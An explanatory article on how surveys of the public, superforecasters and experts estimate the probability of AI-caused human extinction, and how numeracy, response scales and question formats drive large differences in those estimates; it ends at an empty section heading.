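# How People Judge Small Probabilities, and What Their Estimates of AI Extinction Mean

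## What the surveys asked and what people answered

Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so they have asked AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Individual answers range from less than one in a million to more than 90%.

Members of the public tend to give higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The public's typical answer was about five times the superforecasters' in one survey and about 39 times in another. The public may worry too much about AI, or the forecasters too little. The gap may also arise because people have trouble with small probabilities of every kind, and because their answers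 depend on elicitation, which is how a researcher asks for a judgment, including the wording, the response scale, any examples and the order of the questions. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from views about AI and how much from difficulty with numbers without knowing who answered what.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts typically worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or extinction risk in general at universities, research labs or think tanks.

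*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes the procedure. Participants first submitted forecasts on their own. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged the groups, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other before revising their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

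The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. This is a demanding definition of extinction. According to Hadshar's account of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, some teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others answered that an AI might have many means of killing people, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. Someone who takes "extinction" to mean the collapse of civilisation is estimating the probability of a more likely event. The institute asked separately about AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. Superforecasters put the probability of this by 2100 at 2.13% and AI experts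 put it at 12%, several times their figures for extinction.

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, on some of the same questions. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They represent "the public" in the XPT results, though the sample included only graduates.

The institute reports each group's median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

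| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

In the three rows on AI, the experts are all AI experts, and there were only 29 of them, compared with 88 superforecasters. The last row includes experts from all the tournament's fields.

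On every row the public stands between the two specialist groups. For AI extinction by 2100 its median is about five times the superforecasters' but only two thirds of the AI experts'. Anyone who wants to show from these data that the public exaggerates the danger has to assume first that the superforecasters are right and the AI experts wrong. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, present an interview with the institute's research director. Karger told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that his first thought on seeing the public's answers was to wonder what the specialists had added. (He had a second thought when the same people gave far lower numbers in a different response format.)

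The median for 2030 is oddly low at 0.001%, or one in 100,000, so at least half of these graduates entered a very small number, or zero, on a percentage scale. The median for 2050 is a thousand times higher. A simple inability to enter numbers below 1% therefore cannot explain why the public's figures are higher for later dates.

It is also unclear which specialist figures are the fairest to compare with the public's. The table shows the final forecasts of superforecasters and experts, made after months of discussion that the public never had. In their first, private forecasts for 2100, the median was 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The public's 2% is four times the superforecasters' initial figure and a third of the AI experts'.

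The experts were also an unusual group. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another quoted the institute's count that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common. The experts may still be right, but their 3% is the median of 29 people who chose to spend months on the subject, and a different 29 might have given a very different number.

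### A second survey with a much higher median

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults a similar question on 2 and 3 June 2023. Respondents gave a percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities also recruited on Prolific, but adjusted the results to represent the whole adult population. It used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then weighted the prediction for each combination of these traits by the number of people in the country who had it.

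The most common answer was about 1%. The median was 15% and the mean 26%. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 13% of the population would answer exactly zero.

The three numbers differ so much because the answers are lopsided. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. Suppose five people say 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 2% and the mean is 20%, which is far from all five answers. Very high answers affect the median much less, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it hides the spread. The median could be 15% even if many people answered near 1%, many others answered 30% or 50%, and hardly anyone answered 15%. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead and advised people to show the whole distribution.

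Rethink Priorities got 15% and the XPT got 2%, but the two surveys differed in too many ways to tell which differences explain the gap. The samples differed in education and mostly came from different countries. The XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the Rethink Priorities poll came half a year after the release. The poll's respondents also read a public statement, signed by prominent figures in the AI industry and in research, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Reading it may have raised their estimates, though nobody tested this here. Finally, the XPT used a threshold of 5,000 survivors, while Rethink Priorities asked about extinction without giving a threshold.

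Other surveys do not settle the matter. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, includes a Public First poll in which UK citizens put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%. For extinction from any cause this century, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* gives a US median of 5%, the same as the XPT's graduates. The 15% from Rethink Priorities for AI alone is three times as high, even though extinction from AI cannot be more probable than extinction from all causes together. Different people answered the two surveys, so each person may have been consistent. Still, it seems unlikely that one random sample of Americans really considers AI alone so much more dangerous than another considers all causes combined. More likely, asking about AI alone in a poll about AI raises people's estimates.

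All these estimates from the public date from before people began using chatbots widely or from the first months afterward, so neither 2% nor 15% is a reliable guide to what people would answer at the end of 2026.

### How large the gap is

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 is 0.38%. The XPT public's 2% is about 5 times that, and the Rethink Priorities median is about 39 times. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, the most common answer is less than 3 times the superforecasters' median, and the mean is 68 times. The size of the gap depends on the survey and the statistic, so a writer can make it look large or small while quoting the figures accurately.

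A gap can also be measured in percentage points, by subtracting one percentage from the other. The XPT public and the superforecasters are 1.62 points apart, and the Rethink Priorities median is 14.62 points above the superforecasters'. Points and ratios can give quite different impressions of the same data. Between the first and last rounds of the XPT, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters fell from 5.5 points to about 2.6, which looks like the two groups moving toward each other. The ratio fell from 12 to about 8. Karger, who gave the medians behind these figures in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, did not think the two groups had converged much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the tournament, concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

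For small probabilities, the ratio is usually the better measure of disagreement. The experts' median estimate for AI extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', although the two differ by only about 0.02 percentage points. For decisions, the difference in points often matters more, because each added point raises the expected loss from a disaster by the same amount. A large ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that people want different things. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against various global risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

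The gap also depends on what people take for granted. An estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 reflects both whether someone expects very capable AI to arrive in time and what they think it would do if it arrived. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can fully replace human labour at low cost, exists by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts who answered. If a member of the public assumes that such AI is coming and a superforecaster does not, that alone may make their estimates differ by a factor of about four.

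### Why nobody can mark the answers

You can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by collecting all the days on which she gave a 10% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. If about one in ten was, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Estimates of AI extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way because they concern a single event. If it happens, nobody will be left to check them. If it doesn't, the risk could still have been either 0.38% or 15%, since an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen either.

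As a substitute, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. Those who predicted these answers best gave lower estimates of AI extinction. For 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24%, though that second figure comes from five people. If the top superforecasters' median is the right standard, the XPT public's 2% is 23 times too high. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar allows that this may reflect a small social circle whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. It is unknown whether people who are better at predicting their colleagues' answers are also more likely to be right about 2100.

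The tournament's shorter-range questions give a little evidence about forecasters' accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. None of those 38 questions was about extinction. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events, and Karger said in the interview that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. So the gap between the public and the superforecasters does not by itself show which group is wrong.

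Researchers can study how such a number comes about, and it can go wrong at several points. Respondents first have to understand what counts as extinction, by when it would have to happen, and whether to assume that powerful AI will exist. Then they form a judgment, from arguments they have heard, from a feeling, or on the spot because someone asked. Next they have to turn that judgment into a mark on the scale provided, and people with similar views can choose very different numbers. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%, which was also the median in the Rethink Priorities poll. Finally, the researchers combine hundreds of these marks into one figure, and the same answers can produce 1% or 26% depending on how they are summarized.

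## Understanding numbers below one percent

The superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The same probability can be written as 0.0038, 38 in 10,000 or about 1 in 263, and someone who holds this view has to convert it to whichever form the survey asks for. That takes numeracy, here mainly the ability to understand and work with probabilities and proportions. Many people have trouble with numbers this small. If their mistakes mostly raise their answers, part of the gap between the public and the superforecasters could come from errors in arithmetic rather than different views about AI.

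### What the answer requires

*The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* gives 5%, 1 in 20 and 0.05 as an example of one value in three forms. To convert a percentage to a decimal, you divide it by 100. To write it as "1 in X", you divide 100 by the percentage to find X, so 0.38% is about 1 in 263 (100 / 0.38).

| Percent | Decimal | One in X |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | about 1 in 7 |
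| 2% | 0.02 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.38% | 0.0038 | about 1 in 263 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A decimal-point error can make an estimate a hundred times too low or too high. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, or 0.001, might type 0.001 into a box that asks for a percentage and so report 1 in 100,000. Someone who means 0.38% might distrust the decimal point and type 38.

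The "1 in X" form can also mislead people, because a bigger X means a smaller chance. A related mistake is denominator neglect, which *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* discusses for medical treatments tested on groups of unequal size. People look at how many patients died and pay too little attention to how many were in the group. Ten deaths among 1,000 patients can seem worse than five among 100, though the death rate is one-fifth as high.

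Even someone who converts a small probability correctly may have no feel for its size. One in 1,000 and one in 1,000,000 both sound like "almost never", but the first is 1,000 times as likely, about the ratio of eleven and a half days to 17 minutes. As percentages, they are 0.1% and 0.0001%, less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, links low numeracy to this kind of insensitivity to the size of a risk.

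### How many people fail the tests

The shortest of the common numeracy tests, which Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and two colleagues published in 1997, has three questions. In one, which UBC Sauder's *Numeracy* reproduces, people imagine flipping a fair coin 1,000 times and guess how many flips would come up heads. In the other two, they work out 1% of 1,000 and express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage.

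Turning 1 in 1,000 into a percentage is the conversion people find hardest, and the closest to what they must do to answer a question about extinction. In a national US survey that *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites, 30% of people could not turn 20 in 100 into a percentage, 40% could not say what 1% of 1,000 is, and about 75% could not turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. Doctors do much better, but a quarter of 85 doctors at a New Hampshire medical centre still got this last conversion wrong.

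Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001), in *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples*, added seven questions about health risks to three older ones. They tested 463 adults aged 40 and over, most of them well educated. Between 16% and 20% missed the easiest questions, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest risk. Only 32% got all seven new questions right, and only 18% got all three older ones right. Another question from the scale, quoted in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, is whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk. About a quarter of Americans cannot answer a similar question about the risk of a disease, according to the same guide for decision aids.

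*Health numeracy in Japan* shows that people can be competent with ordinary percentages and still have trouble with a number like 0.38%. Participants answered nearly 90% of the Lipkus questions correctly on average, and over 95% of their answers to the risk comparisons were correct. Yet nearly 30% failed each of two conversions involving decimals, one from a fraction to a percentage and the other from a percentage to a frequency.

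Cokely, Galesic and colleagues designed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test because educated people were getting nearly everything right on the older tests (*Measuring Risk Literacy*, 2012). In one of its four questions, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. Test-takers have to work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. The answer is 50%, because out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous.

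In the Berlin sample, mostly current and former university students, the average score was 1.6 out of 4. In *Assessing Risk Literacy Skills*, 13% of the 184 university students who took the test got nothing right and 41% got one question right. These low scores matter less here than the simpler results do, because people can say that AI extinction has a 1 in 263 chance without being able to solve the mushroom problem, but they do need to be able to write 1 in 263 as a percentage.

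The people who answer surveys about AI also differ from the general population. The XPT's public sample and the Rethink Priorities poll's respondents both came from Prolific. Cokely and colleagues report that 42% of 250 people on a similar site, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, answered all three Schwartz questions correctly, more than twice the share among the adults Lipkus and colleagues tested. If Prolific's members are similar, most of them would still miss at least one.

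### Low numeracy and overestimated personal risks

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues wrote their three questions for a study of breast cancer. They sent questionnaires to a random sample of 500 female veterans in New England, and 61% of the eligible women completed them. Each woman received one of four versions at random. All four gave the same facts about how much mammography lowers the average risk of death, but presented them differently. She then estimated her own risk of dying of breast cancer with and without mammography. The researchers counted her as accurate if the difference between her two estimates fitted the facts she had read.

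Among women who had answered none of the three numeracy questions correctly, 5.8% could accurately apply a stated reduction in risk to their own estimate. The share was 8.9% for one correct answer, 23.7% for two and 40% for three, so most women failed even in the best group. The relationship held however the questionnaire presented the facts. But the study measured whether women could adjust an estimate, which they could do correctly even if the estimate was far too high. It is evidence that low numeracy makes answers unreliable, but only indirect evidence that it makes them too large.

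A later study by some of the same researchers, *Women's Perceptions of Breast Cancer Risk* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 1999), measured the overestimates directly. The researchers asked women from a registry of veterans to estimate their chances, out of 1,000, of dying of breast cancer within ten years. They used each woman's risk factors to estimate her actual risk. Of the 201 women with complete data, 98% gave too high a number, and half were too high by a factor of eight or more. The middle half of the overestimates ran from 4-fold to 36-fold, about the same range as the gaps between the public's and the superforecasters' estimates on AI.

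These same women knew a good deal about their risk. Most said correctly that they were less likely to die of breast cancer than of heart disease, and only 10% thought their risk was above average for their age. Their estimates out of 1,000 were unrelated to their actual risks, but their comparisons with other women did bear some relation to them. Even so, almost two thirds of the women at high risk put themselves at average or below. So someone can give a number eight times too high without being eight times too worried. Likewise, a member of the public who says 15% for AI extinction might have a sensible idea of how AI compares with other dangers but not know what number to give it.

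Woloshin and colleagues did not report whether the more numerate women overestimated less. However, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* lists overestimating probabilities among the things associated with low numeracy, and *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* says earlier studies have consistently found that women with low numeracy overestimate their risk of breast cancer. The second paper also tested a computer program that let women explore risks interactively. In a largely Hispanic group in Upper Manhattan, women's estimates became more accurate after they used it, whether their numeracy was high or low. This suggests that the overestimates could be corrected, but the program also taught the women about breast cancer, so better arithmetic may not have been the cause.

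The most useful result for interpreting estimates of AI extinction comes from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which asked people to judge how likely various described individuals were to die of the disease. Participants ranked the individuals much as experts did. Those with higher numeracy judged the risks to be lower, and the difference grew as the risks got smaller. If the same pattern holds for extinction, low numeracy should most affect the estimates of people who believe the chance is tiny. Someone who agrees with the AI experts' 3% can easily enter that number without using a decimal point.

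Poor understanding of numbers may also make risks seem smaller. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* describes interviews with people who had received an estimate of their own risk of disease. Many struggled with the figures, and some confused the probability with the seven-year period it covered or with their body mass index. Participants considered risks of 12% to 23% rather low and no reason to worry. Difficulty with the numbers seemed to be part of the reason, along with a tendency to judge by how healthy they felt. However, these people were interpreting a number they had been given, which is a different task from producing one.

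### When the scale has no small numbers

Some surveys accept only whole percentages, so the smallest answer above zero is 1%, about 2.6 times the superforecasters' median for 2100. A respondent who agrees with that median has to round it to 0% or 1%.

People who think an event is very unlikely, but not impossible, may feel that 0% is not an honest answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used a forecasting scale from 0% to 100% and defined 0% as certainty that the event would never occur. If a scale with that definition allowed only whole percentages, someone who believed the probability was 0.38% would have to choose between 0%, which would claim certainty, and 1%, which is more than twice her estimate.

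Suppose 100 people all share the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but can answer only in whole percentages. Their median answer can't be 0.38%. If they all round to the nearest whole number, the median is 0% and they seem to think extinction is impossible. If they all avoid 0 because it would mean "never", the median is 1% and they seem 2.6 times as worried as the superforecasters. If 62 answer 0 and 38 answer 1, the mean is 0.38%, but the median is still 0%.

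The problem is far worse for earlier dates. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and 1% is 10,000 times that. On a whole-percent scale, estimates of one in a thousand and one in a million look identical.

But the floor cannot explain much of the gap for 2100, because rounding up to the next whole number adds less than one percentage point. The Rethink Priorities median was 15%, so at least half the answers were 15% or more, well above the 1% that rounding up 0.38% would give. Even if a floor of 1% accounted for a factor of 2.6, a factor of about 15 would remain. In the XPT, people could enter numbers as small as 0.001%, so a whole-percent floor could not have raised the graduates' median to 2%.

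A survey can remove the floor by accepting decimals, but it then depends on people handling decimals correctly. The Japanese respondents, who were otherwise very numerate, made mistakes with decimals.

### Whether poor numeracy explains the gap

No published study seems to relate people's numeracy scores to their estimates of extinction risk, from AI or anything else. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online comment on the XPT, a reader proposed a similar analysis that would recalculate the forecasts without the people who understood small probabilities poorly, or give those people less weight. No such analysis appears to have been published. The evidence that numeracy matters therefore comes from studies of breast cancer, COVID-19 and similar risks, where researchers could compare the answers with a real death rate.

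The XPT graduates' median of 0.001% for 2030 counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that people cannot enter numbers below 1%. In a weaker version, people may use a string of zeros to mean "practically impossible" without a clear idea of the difference between 0.001% and 0.1%. Once an event seems possible, they may jump straight to 1% as the smallest number that feels like a real chance. This fits the graduates' median, which rose a thousandfold between the 2030 and 2050 questions and then only doubled by 2100. The same pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will be harmless for a few years and dangerous after that. The superforecasters' median rose 300-fold from 2030 to 2050, and presumably not all of them misunderstood decimals. Some of the graduates who typed 0.001 may also have meant one in a thousand, in which case the 2030 figure is partly a numerical mistake.

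Education makes the evidence harder to interpret. In the two experiments in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, people with more education had higher numeracy and also understood risks better. Educated people may also know more about disease, or about AI, and give different estimates for that reason. Cokely and colleagues tried to separate numeracy from general ability by comparing how well each test predicted people's understanding of everyday risks, such as claims about medical treatments and weather forecasts. Before any adjustment, the Lipkus scale had a standardised coefficient of 0.20, meaning that a person one standard deviation higher in numeracy scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher in understanding. This fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for fluid intelligence, and to a statistically insignificant 0.08 after they adjusted instead for scores on a short test of impulsive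 thinking. The coefficient for the written Berlin test fell less, from 0.34 to 0.31 and 0.23 after the same adjustments. Numeracy therefore probably has some effect of its own, but older studies that used only the easier tests may have attributed effects of general ability to it.

If low numeracy were the main cause of high estimates, you would expect college graduates to give lower estimates than the general public. Graduates did give a lower estimate for AI extinction, 2% compared with the public's 15%, but the surveys also differed in wording, timing and much else. For extinction from any cause, the graduates' median was no lower than that of the broader US sample in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. Comparing separate surveys is a crude test, and a proper one would compare people who have similar education and knowledge of AI but differ in numeracy.

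Any doubt about how people judge small probabilities would also have to cover the superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought they should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public and so less affected by the form of a question. That is plausible because they have practiced a lot, but mostly on events far more likely than one in a thousand. Karger was more cautious in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, saying that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events from either superforecasters or experts.

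## The same question asked in percent and as one in X

After its first survey of college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same sample about extinction again. The graduates had first entered a percentage from 0 to 100. In the follow-up, they filled in X in the phrase "a 1 in X chance". They also saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000).

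| Question | Median in percent format | Median in one-in-X format, with examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. That drop is much larger than the original fivefold gap between the graduates and the superforecasters, and it reverses which group gives the higher estimate. If the graduates really believe the chance is 1 in 30 million, they think AI extinction is about 114,000 times less likely than superforecasters do, and we would have to explain why the public worries so little.

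The difference matters a great deal in weighing costs and benefits. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die), while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

The median for AI extinction, as a share of the median for extinction from any cause, hardly changed between formats. It was 40% when the graduates answered in percent and 50% when they answered as one in X. They may have had a fairly steady idea of how much of the danger comes from AI, but very little idea of how large the danger is. The women in the breast cancer study showed a similar pattern.

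### Two changes at once

The graduates probably had not learned anything reassuring about AI, since coin tosses and lightning deaths are no evidence about it. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result cannot show which change lowered the answers. The graduates were also answering for a second time. Someone who has said 2%, and then sees the question again beside a list of very rare events, might reasonably suspect that the researchers thought 2% was too high.

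People who discussed the result online disagreed about the cause. One thought the percent format raises answers and the one-in-X format lowers them, whatever examples come with the question. This participant reasoned that most percentages people see, such as a party's chance of winning an election, are between 5% and 95%, while "one in a million" reminds them of lotteries. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more, and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects.

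In that experiment, one group would see the rare events with their probabilities in percent (50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the future president), then answer in percent. The other group would use the one-in-X format but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples caused the fall, the percent group should give tiny numbers and the one-in-X group should stay near its old answers. If the format caused it, the reverse should happen. A third group using the one-in-X format with no examples would also help, because common examples might pull answers up.

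The closest existing evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015). Participants estimated how likely various hazards were, using different scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw the likelihoods of other risks. In one of the three experiments, they saw these as a risk ladder, a list of hazards ordered by likelihood. The choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and seeing the other risks did not weaken this effect. Seeing them did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but it changed estimates of more common events less.

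So the format and the examples probably both contributed to the 600,000-fold fall in the institute's survey. But Persoskie and Downs studied ordinary hazards, and we can't tell from their result how much of the fall came from each cause.

### What the graduates may have meant

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, although the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

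The ten reference probabilities could work like that wheel. But they ran from 1 in 2 to at least as low as 1 in 10 million, and anchoring alone doesn't explain why the graduates answered near the low end rather than the middle. The median of 1 in 30 million means that at least half of them thought AI extinction less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. They seem to have looked for the lowest probability on the list, and many seem to have given an even lower one.

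A more flattering explanation is that the examples helped people understand small numbers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Perhaps a graduate who first wrote 2% meant that extinction almost certainly wouldn't happen, and had no feel for how often 2% events happen. Comparing extinction with lightning deaths would then help her see that 2% is too high if she thinks AI extinction is much less likely than her own death by lightning.

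A further test by the institute makes this explanation less convincing. When it removed the rarest examples from the list and asked again, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. If someone had worked out that the chance was about 1 in 30 million, removing the example of the future president would give her no reason to change her answer. Karger did not say how many people "several" was, or what the new median was, so most respondents may have kept their earlier numbers.

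As he pointed out, these people may be badly calibrated, or they may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" both mean "very unlikely". People answering in percent would naturally express that as 1% or 2%, while people shown a list of rare events would choose its last line. A participant in the online discussion added that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are the same probability. Anyone who wants to sound unworried therefore has to give a lower probability in the one-in-X format.

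These explanations can all be partly true, even of one person, but they affect how the numbers should be used. If the examples improved people's understanding, the second answers should replace the first. If people were only saying "very unlikely" in whatever terms the survey supplied, neither median is an estimate of a probability, and it is doubtful how far such answers reflect beliefs at all.

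### How the scale steers the answer

The follow-up is an extreme case of something that happens with many response scales. Suppose a survey asks people to mark a probability on a ten-centimetre line running from 0% to 100%. Every probability below 1% falls within the first millimetre. The superforecasters' 0.38% would be less than half a millimetre from the zero end, too close to tell apart from zero.

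A logarithmic scale gives equal space to each factor of ten. One that runs from 1 in 10 million to certainty has seven equal steps, and 1 in 1,000 is as far from 1 in 10,000 as 10% is from 100%. This makes room for small probabilities, but it also changes what a careless mark means. The midpoint is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 50% on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%. A mark one seventh of the way along means one in a million, compared with about 14% on the ordinary scale. Someone who has no definite number in mind and just marks a point near the low end will therefore seem alarmed on the ordinary scale and almost indifferent on the logarithmic one.

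Woloshin and colleagues, who also studied women's estimates of breast cancer risk, tested a compromise, a "magnifier scale" that runs from 0% to 100% with the part between 0% and 1% enlarged. When people estimated their chance of having sextuplets, the median was 1 in 100 on the normal scale and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. Estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change.

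The typical participant probably didn't think that one parent in a hundred would have six babies at once. This supports the idea that people use 1% when they want the smallest number that feels like a real chance.

The magnifier and the normal scale did about equally well on validity, reliability and ease of use, but only the magnifier could measure beliefs about chances below 1%. The "1 in x" scale performed poorly, and people found it very difficult to use. This weakens the case for preferring the graduates' second set of answers, which the institute collected in the same format. The examples may have made the format easier to use, but the findings of Persoskie and Downs give little support for this. They found that comparisons did not weaken the effect of the scale, and they found no evidence that comparisons brought people's numbers closer to their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

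Volpp (2005) and his co-authors compared the magnifier with a standard scale and described the magnifier's purpose as reducing elevated perceptions of unlikely health events. This aim makes sense in medicine, where researchers often know from death records that patients' estimates are too high. Nobody has such records for AI extinction, so a scale that lowers people's estimates could make them more accurate or less accurate.

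Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that the probabilities people give also depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. With two options, "AI causes extinction" and "AI does not cause extinction", the starting point is 50%. If the question lists AI, nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid, some other cause and no extinction, the starting point for AI is one in six, or about 17%. Fox and Clemen found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

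Answer ranges can have the same effect. If a survey that offers "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%" splits the first range into four, a person who spreads her belief over all the ranges will put more of it below 1%. Some respondents apparently treated the ten examples in the follow-up as if they were answer options, and a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million can easily consist mostly of rare events.

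Even the layout of a page can affect the probabilities people give. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes how researchers asked specialists in cancer of the oesophagus for a large number of probabilities about their own patients. The doctors marked several probabilities on a single line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so little guidance, and the researchers noticed what looked like a bias towards "aesthetically distributed marks", meaning that the doctors seemed to space their marks to look nice.

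The researchers then asked the doctors to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics and say how many would have a given outcome. The doctors found this hard too, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands and they struggled to picture 100 such patients. This is much harder for AI extinction. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million would have to picture 30 million versions of this century, with AI killing everyone in one of them.

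### Other ways to ask

Before the tournament's results came out, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. They wanted forecasters to supply their own cut-off points instead of choosing from ranges set by researchers. For example, a forecaster might give the number of deaths from some cause that she thinks has only a 1% chance of being reached, then do the same for 0.1%. The researcher still picks the probabilities, though, and one who stops at 0.1% learns less about a one-in-a-million risk than one who goes on to ask about smaller probabilities.

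They also suggested breaking an unlikely event into steps. A forecaster could estimate the chance that very capable AI arrives, then the chance that people lose control of it if it does, and so on, and multiply the answers. Four steps at 20% each give 0.16%, so the forecaster never has to estimate a tiny number directly. The drawback is that errors multiply too. If the right figure for every step is 10%, each estimate is only double what it should be, but the final answer is 16 times what it should be.

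After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute, proposed asking participants instead whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as lightning. A reader of the post suggested using orders of magnitude, so that answers wouldn't depend on how much people know about lightning. People would first say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower, and then narrow it down. Their answers would still depend on where the list of ranges stops, and Fox and Clemen's work suggests that a longer list would probably produce lower answers.

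The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise them. In the follow-up, for example, a graduate who put AI extinction at 1 in 30 million could learn that this is a hundred times less likely than her own death by lightning. If she is happy with that comparison, her number deserves more weight than if it surprises her. The same check would work for someone who said 2%, which is 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning.

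### Testing the formats on events with known frequencies

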